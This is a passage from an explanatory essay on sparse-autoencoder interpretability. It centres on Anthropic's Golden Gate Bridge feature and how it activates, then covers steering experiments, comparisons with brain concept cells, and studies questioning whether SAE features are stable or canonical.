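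1. the Golden Gate Bridge (feature 34M/31164353)
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including foreign ones such as the Königin-Luise-Brücke
5. the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

A search like this always ranks some feature first, just as some neuron ranked first when Google's researchers looked for cats. It is more impressive that a search with a picture found the same feature. Some features respond to almost any image, so Anthropic's researchers excluded those active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the rest, 34M/31164353 was the most active on a picture of the bridge. The next most active were two features for places in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers, followed by one for landmarks and nature trails.

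### Strong activations

The passages that activate the feature most strongly are essentially all references to the bridge. To go beyond the top of the list, Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, score how well the description fitted the text:

- 0: the bridge is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: the bridge is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part of it far from the token where the feature is active.
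- 2: the bridge is loosely related to that token, or related to the text around it.
- 3: the description cleanly identifies the token.

Opus judged the strongest activations to be highly consistent with the description. The scores fell as the activations got weaker, much as they had for the Arabic feature in the one-layer model. The researchers checked a number of the scores by hand, and it is not hard for a language model to tell whether a text mentions a famous bridge.

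The researchers had picked this feature and three others as examples because their meanings seemed straightforward. The other three respond to brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. High scores for these four are weak evidence about a typical feature, but they also scored a random selection of features, whose activations were significantly more specific than those of neurons in the preceding layer.

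The feature also fires strongly on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each language, it had the highest average activation of any feature. The researchers had removed any English in parentheses, which might otherwise have activated the feature. The Greek text spells out the English sounds of "Golden Gate", while the Vietnamese name, Cầu Cổng Vàng, translates the words, so a particular spelling or sound can't explain the result.

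The response to pictures is more surprising, because the SAE was trained only on text. If Claude represented a pictured bridge along a direction unrelated to the one for the words, the SAE could hardly have picked it up, so Claude must represent the picture and the words in partly the same way. But the researchers chose the example images by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons. The examples show that the feature can respond to pictures of the bridge, but not how reliably it does so or how many other pictures activate it.

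### Weak activations

Most of the feature's activations are weak, and the name doesn't fit them well. Aizi (2024) made this objection in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong two weeks after the paper came out. He agreed that the feature corresponds to the bridge when it is very active, but pointed out that for a typical token that activates it, the bridge is irrelevant by the paper's own rubric. Reading the graph by eye, he estimated that the name fits fewer than 10 percent of activations, and possibly only 1 percent. He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate only in extreme cases.

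Someone who only wants to turn the feature up and watch the model's behaviour can ignore the weak activations, but they matter if a feature is used as an alarm. Aizi gives the example of a system that shuts the model down whenever a feature for errors in code is active. Such an alarm would keep going off when the code had no errors, and raising its threshold would make it miss some real errors.

This problem is hard to avoid when a concept is rare. Suppose one token in a million is about the bridge, and the feature responds weakly to one in 50,000 of the others. There will then be 20 irrelevant activations for every relevant one. AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit was a poor detector for the same reason. The bridge feature could be a better one if nearly all its strong activations are about the bridge, because a high threshold would then remove most of the errors.

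Templeton and colleagues had noticed that specificity falls at low activations and offered several possible explanations:

- The strength of the activation might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present.
- The feature might respond strongly to the bridge itself and weakly to related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
- The SAE might separate concepts imperfectly.
- Overlapping directions might interfere with each other, in which case Claude itself would have trouble activating the feature on exactly the right text.
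- The label might be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mainly when the feature is weakly active.

The feature's neighbours lend some support to the idea that it responds weakly to related things. The researchers compared the directions of features and found that those closest to the bridge's were for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County are further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye are further still. Anthropic's summary also lists the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in the city, among the neighbours. When directions overlap, a passage about Alcatraz can move Claude's activations some way along the bridge's direction even if it never mentions the bridge.

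But passages about related things can't explain all the activations if Aizi has read the graph correctly. He found that the typical activation scores 0, and the rubric gives a 1 to anything vaguely related, so a passage about Alcatraz should usually score at least 1. Interference from unrelated concepts and flaws in the SAE seem more likely to cause the activations that score 0.

Templeton and colleagues were not very worried, because they doubted that very weak activations mean much. They had found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the rebuilt activations much worse. They also argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. This is a good reply for any single token, but over a large body of text it depends on how rare the strong activations are. If 10 percent of activations are at 60 percent of the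 maximum and the rest are at 5 percent, the strong ones make up 57 percent of the total activation. If only 1 percent are strong, they make up 11 percent. Aizi's two readings of the graph, 10 percent and 1 percent, therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the name covers most of what the feature contributes.

### How often the feature misses the bridge

The rubric measures specificity, because it is applied only to text where the feature is active. Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of text about the bridge, including text where the feature is inactive. A program can find Arabic script by checking the characters, but for most concepts someone has to write or select the examples, and may choose unusually obvious ones. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it will seem to miss examples that fall outside what it represents. Templeton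 and colleagues gave these reasons for not measuring sensitivity rigorously, and offered the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check, though an encyclopedia's opening sentence about the bridge is about as easy a test as there could be.

As a simple improvement, Aizi suggested searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how active the feature is at each occurrence. This would still miss passages that describe the bridge without naming it, but it would reveal an important limitation if the feature often failed to activate on the exact phrase.

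Two months after the paper, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a more ambitious attempt. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant each of the four showcase concepts was. They then checked whether the matching feature was active anywhere in the highly rated snippets. The snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, contained too little about the Golden Gate Bridge to give a result for that feature.

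The other three features were mostly inactive, even in snippets that were clearly about their concepts. The brain sciences feature was inactive on a passage about how scar tissue in the nervous system stops nerve fibres from growing, and the tourist attractions feature was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat. Other features responded to some of the text that these features missed. One tended to fire close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature was inactive. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, was active in every snippet that scored 9 or 10 for tourist attractions. Anthropic's researchers concluded that several features may represent a broad topic together, and that people should be careful about describing one feature as if it fully represented a concept. Even groups of features that the researchers could interpret did not account for all the clear examples.

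The bridge feature may well be more sensitive than these three. The bridge is a single object, and most passages about it will use its name, whereas "brain sciences" covers an enormous range of text. This is a guess, because the researchers published no sensitivity figure for the bridge.

A later method avoids labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. Of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable in one large dictionary, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts.

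A bad score could mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts, so people compared a sample of the failed texts with the feature's real examples without knowing which were which. They judged 79 percent of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of other real examples, so unsuitable texts did not explain the bad scores.

These averages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's far worse results, because the two studies tested different things. Tian and colleagues tested whether a feature responds to text like its own examples, while Anthropic's researchers tested whether it responds to the concept people had named it after. If the brain sciences feature stands for discussions of popular neuroscience books, it could score well on the first test and still miss most neuroscience. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out rare features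 and those that stopped responding when the text was cut short, which removed 79 percent of features from the million-feature dictionaries. The remaining features probably score higher than the excluded ones would have. The decline in larger dictionaries suggests that one with 34 million features may do poorly, although Sonnet is a much larger model than Gemma 2 2B and presumably has more concepts to fill it.

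### Whether a single neuron does the same job

The residual stream has essentially no natural axes, but neurons in every earlier layer add their output to it. A feature could therefore be a copy of one of those neurons, which would make the SAE unnecessary for finding it. To test this, Templeton and colleagues correlated the activations of a random sample of features from the 1M dictionary with those of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected a random set of features alongside their best matches and saw almost no resemblance in meaning. The bridge feature comes from a different dictionary, so it was not in the sample.

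Aizi drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He simulated random features and neurons and never got a correlation as high as 0.02, so he considered 0.3 remarkably large. He is right that chance alone would not produce a correlation of 0.3. With 100,000 tokens, correlations between unrelated series typically differ from zero by about 0.003, and even the largest of 240,000 such correlations (his estimate of the number of neurons) should be only about 0.015. But real features and neurons respond to the same text, and the neurons contribute to the features, so some correlation is inevitable. The figure of 0.3 is also an upper limit for those 82 percent of features, not their typical value.

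A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for 9 percent of the variation in the feature's activation, as one would expect if many neurons each contribute a little to a concept. The other 18 percent of features had a neuron with a higher correlation, so some of these features may be close to single neurons.

The neurons were also harder to interpret than the features. The researchers inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. In a comparison of 100 of each, descriptions written by Claude 3 Opus predicted feature activations significantly better than neuron activations.

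### The feature beside a concept cell

The bridge feature is often compared to the Jennifer Aniston cell. The two have a good deal in common, but the evidence for them has different strengths:

| | Concept cell | Golden Gate Bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Different pictures, and for some cells the written and spoken name | Text in at least seven languages, and pictures |
| Exclusivity | An estimated 50 to 150 things for the average cell | Strong activations nearly all concern the bridge, but weak ones often don't |
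| Inputs tested | About 100 pictures, six times each | Millions of tokens of text, and some hand-picked pictures |
| Redundancy | Many cells per concept | One feature with this label, and several that overlap with it |
| Physical form | One neuron | A direction in the residual stream |

The bridge feature and the Aniston cell are both impressively invariant. Rey and colleagues report that researchers could tell from the firing of concept cells which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person. The feature's response across languages is comparable, and few concept cells have passed an equally demanding test, such as responding to a person's written name as well as their pictures. For pictures, however, the evidence is better for the Aniston cell, because its discoverers reported results for all the pictures they showed, while the published evidence for the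 bridge feature consists mostly of chosen examples.

The feature has much stronger evidence than a concept cell that it responds to only one concept, at least in text. A hundred pictures are too few to show what else a concept cell responds to, but the researchers who studied Claude could rank passages from a huge collection by how strongly they activated the feature. Anything else common in that collection that activated the feature as strongly as the bridge does should have appeared near the top. The ranking doesn't cover kinds of input missing from the collection, such as conversations between a user and the model.

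The feature's many weak activations seem to set it apart from a concept cell partly because researchers count responses differently for the two. The 2005 study counted only firing far above a neuron's baseline as a response, whereas an SAE feature counts as active at any value above zero. A similar threshold for the feature would remove most of its irrelevant activations. Without a threshold, a concept cell would also have many weak responses, like the Oprah Winfrey cell's response to Whoopi Goldberg.

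A concept cell's response also depends on the patient's task. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of them also responded, after a delay, to a picture of something else, but only when the task required the patient to compare it with the neuron's own concept. A researcher looking only at the screen would have counted these responses as errors, although the patient had good reason to be thinking of the concept. Some of the feature's apparent errors could have a similar cause, since the rubric covers only the text and not what Claude is working out from it.

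Redundancy is harder to compare. In the brain, a concept has so many cells that losing one would not be noticeable. The dictionary has one feature with this label, but at least four others are active on the bridge's name, and those others together specify the bridge fairly well. If many neurons contribute to the feature's direction, losing one of them would not affect the feature much either.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction in Claude's residual stream, where the outputs of neurons add up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a short post for the public, describes it more loosely as "a specific combination of neurons". The SAE has a single unit for the bridge, with its own weights and threshold, which behaves much like a grandmother cell when strongly active. But the unit is part of the SAE, which the researchers built to read Claude's activations, and Claude works without it.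 In a brain, the closest counterpart to the direction would be a pattern of firing across many cells.

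## What happened when the feature was turned up

To test whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects what Claude writes, Templeton and colleagues changed the feature's activation while the model was running. Researchers call this steering.

### Setting one feature by hand

At each token, steering takes five steps:

1. The model runs as usual up to its middle layer, which gives the activations *x*.
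2. The SAE encodes *x* into feature activations and decodes them into the rebuilt version, *x̂*.
3. The researchers subtract *x̂* from *x* to get the error, which is the part of the activations that the SAE misses.
4. They replace one feature's activation, *f*ᵢ, with a value of their choice, α. They leave the other features alone and decode again.
5. They add the error back, and the model's remaining layers continue from the result.

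Changing one activation from *f*ᵢ to α moves the rebuilt version by (α − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction. Adding the error back restores everything else, so the overall effect is:

new activations = *x* + (α − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

The SAE's errors cancel out, and the procedure amounts to moving the activations some distance along one direction. Without the fifth step, Claude would have continued from rebuilt activations that miss up to 35 percent of the variance in the originals, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of steering from the effect of that loss.

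The earlier example of three concepts in two neurons shows how setting one feature very high can hide another concept. Concept A is present at strength 2, so the activations are (2, 0), and the SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) with an error of (0.5, 0). Suppose concept B normally never exceeds a strength of 1, and a researcher sets its feature to 10. B's direction is (−0.5, 0.87), so the edited reconstruction is (−3.5, 8.7), and adding the error gives (−3, 8.7). A later layer that measures how far this point lies along each direction gets about 9 for B and −3 for A. If the layer applies ReLU, the −3 becomes 0, so the layer doesn't detect A even though A is still in the text.

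### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues measured steering strength in multiples of a feature's maximum, the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training text. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also held a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Claude normally answered "Walk", but with the feature turned up it suggested walking across the bridge.

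Later that week, in May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude called Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for pet pelican names, it first suggested "Golden Gate", because of the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". In a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, it told him to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination", which it said would remain open to pedestrians.

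Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, unlike further training or a prompt telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge. The text Claude received contained no request for this behaviour. The change was precise in that it altered a single number on the SAE's list, but its effects were broad, spreading to topics such as pelicans and pretzels.

### From inputs to outputs

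The researchers had named the feature based only on the texts and pictures that activate it. When they turned it up in conversations where it would normally have been inactive, the name correctly predicted what Claude would write about. This was not guaranteed because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function.

Golden Gate Claude mostly shows that the feature can make Claude mention a topic. Some of the paper's other experiments are harder tests. One feature responds to many kinds of errors in computer code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers held this feature at three times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message for a program that had no error. When they held it at minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted what a faulty program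 would have printed without the fault. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the program without the fault, though the researchers warn that this result was sensitive to the prompt's details.

Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. The researchers turned it up while Claude was reading a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. In both cases, Claude's answers changed as they would have if the program had been different, which would be hard to explain if the features only made Claude more likely to use words such as "error" or "sum".

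These are chosen successes, and the paper gives no success rate for randomly selected features. In a later Anthropic study, Esin Durmus and colleagues steered 29 features to see how they affected social biases. They found that features with labels about discrimination could affect outputs on the subject without predictably making them more or less discriminatory. A label based on the inputs that activate a feature may therefore predict the topic of the feature's effect but not its direction.

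### Strengths that never occur in normal text

Ten times its maximum is far above any value the bridge feature reached on the text used to train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found that they typically had to go beyond a feature's observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features are normally active together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the features for bridges in general and for landmarks are also active. If this explanation is right, the extra strength makes up for the missing features. But the results would look the same if the feature had little influence of its own at normal strengths.

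Turning a feature up strongly also affects other concepts. If the direction for Alcatraz overlaps with the bridge's by 0.5, holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum shifts the reading along Alcatraz's direction by five times that maximum. Even an overlap of 0.04, typical of two random directions in a network with 512 neurons, produces a shift of 0.4 times the maximum. At a hundred times the maximum, that shift grows to four times the maximum, for a huge number of unrelated concepts at once. This may be why Claude produced nonsense at such strengths, like the same token repeated indefinitely. At ten times the maximum, though, the documented replies were about the bridge rather than Alcatraz or San Francisco in general, so the direction seems to carry quite specific information.

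A direction can also push words into the output without responding to those words in the input. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature was strongly active on the word "primary", but turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat the word "school". Another feature raised the probability of the word "hair" and produced fairly coherent sentences about a girl's hair, although none of the tokens that activated it most were forms of "hair". Someone who saw only the second steering result would probably call it a hair feature and expect it to respond to that word.

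Turning a feature off in text where the model might need it is a better test of its normal role than turning it up. Templeton and colleagues did this for the features active on two prompts, one of which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each feature to zero and compared the change in the output with how active the feature had been. The correlation was only 0.12, so activation accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in effect. Attribution, a quick estimate of each feature's effect, had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effect. Two prompts are very little evidence, but they suggest that a feature's activation is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's next word.

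### A coffee feature and a coffin

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) instead used Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They used public SAEs for all 32 of its layers, each with 32,768 features labelled by another language model.

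One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved much as the researchers had hoped. It was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. They wrote test sentences for each level of Anthropic's four-point rubric, and the feature's activation rose with each level. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the feature turned up it continued with coffee. The researchers also gave it a sentence about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. Llama normally completed this with "100% Arabica coffee", but with the feature turned down it wrote "100% natural" and went on to describe a high-protein product. The second result is closer to a test of how the model normally uses the feature, because the model would otherwise have mentioned coffee.

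A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave Llama a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The feature's effect on the output therefore matched what it responded to, but its label was wrong. A feature labelled "Morocco" similarly responded to words such as "morsel" and "morals". The Golden Gate Bridge feature probably doesn't have this problem, because it also responds to the bridge's Vietnamese name.

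Other features had a plausible label but an unexpected effect:

| Label of the feature | Beginning of the text | Continuation as the coefficient rises |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball at 0, soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita at 0, coffee at 5, hot tea first and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird at 0, American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

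These coefficients multiply the feature's direction, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's multiples of the maximum. At a coefficient of 8, the second feature also began to damage Llama's grammar, while some features had no visible effect until the coefficient reached 10 or more. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and have little influence in late ones.

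Context also affected when features were active, even before any steering. A feature in layer 18 labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after phrases such as "cup of", including in "cup of poison". The same layer had five features with labels about coffee. The researchers wrote a list of words to suit each label, but the features' activations did not match the lists, so the labels did not help them choose which of the five to steer.

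Ronge and colleagues offer only examples, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are. They reasonably argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use steering for safety. The change from baseball to soccer is one of the weaker examples. They show one continuation per setting, sampled with some randomness, so a small push may have tipped a close choice between sports. Their dictionaries are also about a thousandth the size of Anthropic's largest one.

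Durmus and colleagues found that coefficients between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's score on a test of general knowledge. Ronge and colleagues make a good point in reply: a feature that does nothing would also pass this safety test.

### Directions found without an SAE

If steering works only along an SAE's directions, its success is good evidence that the SAE has found something special. Templeton and colleagues compared seven features with directions they built by a simpler method. For each feature, they took the average activations for one or two examples of the concept and subtracted the average for similar texts without it. The resulting direction worked about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement, but failed for the other five concepts, which included secrecy, flattery and errors in code. However, the researchers had chosen the seven features because steering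 with them worked, and they noted that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on a larger scale with two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for each layer they studied and gave the simpler methods 72 examples with each concept and 72 without. The steered model then had to answer ordinary instructions while working in the concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

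score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but an answer with a 0 on any rating scores 0. This scoring is strict on steering like Golden Gate Claude's, where a reply to a request for a pretzel recipe can be full of the concept but useless as a recipe.

Prompting, or simply telling the model to include the concept, scored highest, with an average of 0.894. The difference between average activations scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. For every method that pushes activations, a stronger push made the model worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing, for each concept, the SAE feature that best detected it in labelled examples. These features steered slightly worse than the ones with the original labels, scoring 0.157.

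Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract meanings. Arad and colleagues argued that the problem was choosing features by what activates them. They gave each feature an output score by turning it up after the neutral words "In my experience," and checking whether the words it should promote became more likely. High output scores were most common in the later layers, and features rarely scored high on both this measure and a measure of whether they respond to the words they promote. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, steering improved considerably. These are the results for two layers of the larger Gemma 2 model:

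| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, tested by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
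| SAE features, selected by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The selected features scored about three times as high as those in the original test, but selection accounts for only part of this gain. Arad and colleagues got higher scores than the original test even without selection, possibly because they used different instructions or because the rating model is inconsistent. Selection raised their own baseline by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. It also dropped every concept whose feature failed the test, whereas the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. The selected features seem to steer much better than typical ones, but this doesn't mean SAEs match the trained methods on whatever concept a user might choose.

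Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got similar results with better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features whose activity in a post best predicted a tag, filtered the matches, kept the best 50 for each site, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several sites, SAE steering did about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. The filtering included Arad and colleagues' output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Features chosen from their inputs alone were surprisingly good at producing the matching topic.

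The two studies selected features differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that better detectors don't steer better. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, even if the best one available was poor. Jørgensen and Hansen could search across all features and tags and keep only the closest matches. A label that fits a feature's inputs very well may therefore be a fairly good guide to its effect, while one that is merely the best available may not be. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's label fits very well, at least when the feature is strongly active.

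Steering a single feature may also be the wrong approach. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual practice of choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not find the most effective set. Features whose directions resemble that of a classifier trained to detect the behaviour worked about as well as the most correlated ones. The paper suggests including related features that the SAE has split from one another, which fits Anthropic's suspicion that its large increases in a feature's activation were compensating for related features it had left out.

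Prompting's lead is weak evidence about how models represent concepts, because developers train models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to a model and see it as more useful for checking a feature's label than for running a product. The success of simpler directions is more relevant to interpretation. If researchers can make a model write about a concept by pushing its activations along any of several directions, the effect can't show that the model uses the SAE's direction.

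### Electric current in the brain's face areas

Neuroscientists have done a similar experiment. Some parts of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, respond more strongly to faces than to other things. In *Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception* (2012), Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues studied a patient with electrodes on the surface of the right temporal lobe. They used a brain scan and recordings from the electrodes to locate two of these areas, then passed a mild current through them. The areas were about half an inch apart, according to Medical Xpress's *Precisely targeted electrical brain stimulation alters perception of faces, study finds* (2012).

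During stimulation, faces looked distorted to the patient, but other objects did not. Faces looked normal when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, and when they stimulated a nearby pair of electrodes that did not respond selectively to faces. As with the bridge feature, the researchers had identified the areas by what they respond to, and intervening on them affected that same thing. The result from the nearby electrodes makes the finding more convincing because it shows that stimulating just any spot in this part of the brain would not have distorted faces.

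The patient could still name pictures of famous people without a significant loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that activity in these areas can change how a face looks, but not that a person needs normal activity there to recognise someone. It also provides no evidence about single cells, because an electrode of this kind affects a whole patch of tissue. The current distorted faces in general, whereas steering made Claude write about one particular bridge.

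Later work found that selective responses do not guarantee an effect. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports stimulation at 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of which were selective for faces. Patients reported distorted faces at some selective sites but not all, and never when the current was off. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because time and equipment at the bedside did not allow the usual controls. Both sides of the brain have areas that respond selectively to faces, but in a group of ten patients only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. Stimulation on the left produced other visual effects, such as flashes of light. These left-sided areas resemble the "primary" feature in Gemma 2, which responded reliably to a word but had no matching effect on the output.

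Even when stimulating one brain area changes how faces look, the change may come partly from effects in other areas. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient with electrodes in several face-selective areas. Stimulating any one of four areas made distant areas less selective for faces, including areas on the other side of the brain. Similarly, when the feature is turned up, all of Claude's later layers process the changed activations, so the talk of tolls and suspension cables depends on that processing as well as on the feature's direction.

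## Whether the features belong to the network or to the method

Steering along an SAE's directions works, but so does steering along directions that researchers find in simpler ways. Successful steering therefore doesn't settle whether an SAE finds units that the network uses or imposes a convenient list on activity that could be divided in many ways. If the units exist independently of the SAE, the list shouldn't depend much on the size of the dictionary or on randomness in training. It should also cover the concepts the network has learned, and an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should do clearly worse.

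### One San Francisco feature or eleven

Templeton and colleagues found a single feature for San Francisco in the smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. It split into two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. Splits like this are often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both features are easy to understand, and anyone who wants a single feature for the letter can combine them.

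Chanin and colleagues also identified the more serious problem of absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along one direction and the word "short" along another at right angles to it. When the word "short" appears, both are present at strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each needs a total activation of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same point by itself with an activation of 1.41, and the "starts with S" feature can stay off. This has no drawback elsewhere, because "short" never appears without its S. The sparsity penalty therefore favors an SAE whose general feature fails to activate on some of the words it should cover.

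The researchers first showed this with four made-up concepts. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general concept stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One feature responded to most words that start with S but not to "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature did far more than switching off any other to stop Gemma from naming the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off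 had no significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. It may be one reason Anthropic's brain sciences feature was inactive on so much text about the brain. Gemma can identify "short" as starting with S, so the "starts with S" feature's failure to activate on that word comes from the method.

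Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary of the right size would solve these problems. By "canonical" they mean a list that is unique, complete and made of items that can't be broken down further. They trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which meant they added new information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary half the size.

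Larger dictionaries also seemed to merge concepts. For example, an SAE might use a single feature for "blue square" instead of separate ones for "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE to rebuild each of the first SAE's directions from a shorter list of components. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

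This is good evidence that the size of the dictionary partly determines what counts as a single item, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no unit for Einstein. A network could have an Einstein unit whose direction is close to the directions for scientists and Germans simply because similar words tend to follow all three. The second SAE also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and since it uses the same method as the first, its components may be no more basic than the features it breaks down.

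### The same training with a different seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired up the features of two SAEs to make the average overlap as large as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction each had an overlap of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

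The two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features. The two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features looked interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test, so someone with only one SAE would have had no reason to doubt it, but its overlap with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

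Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. The results depended heavily on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
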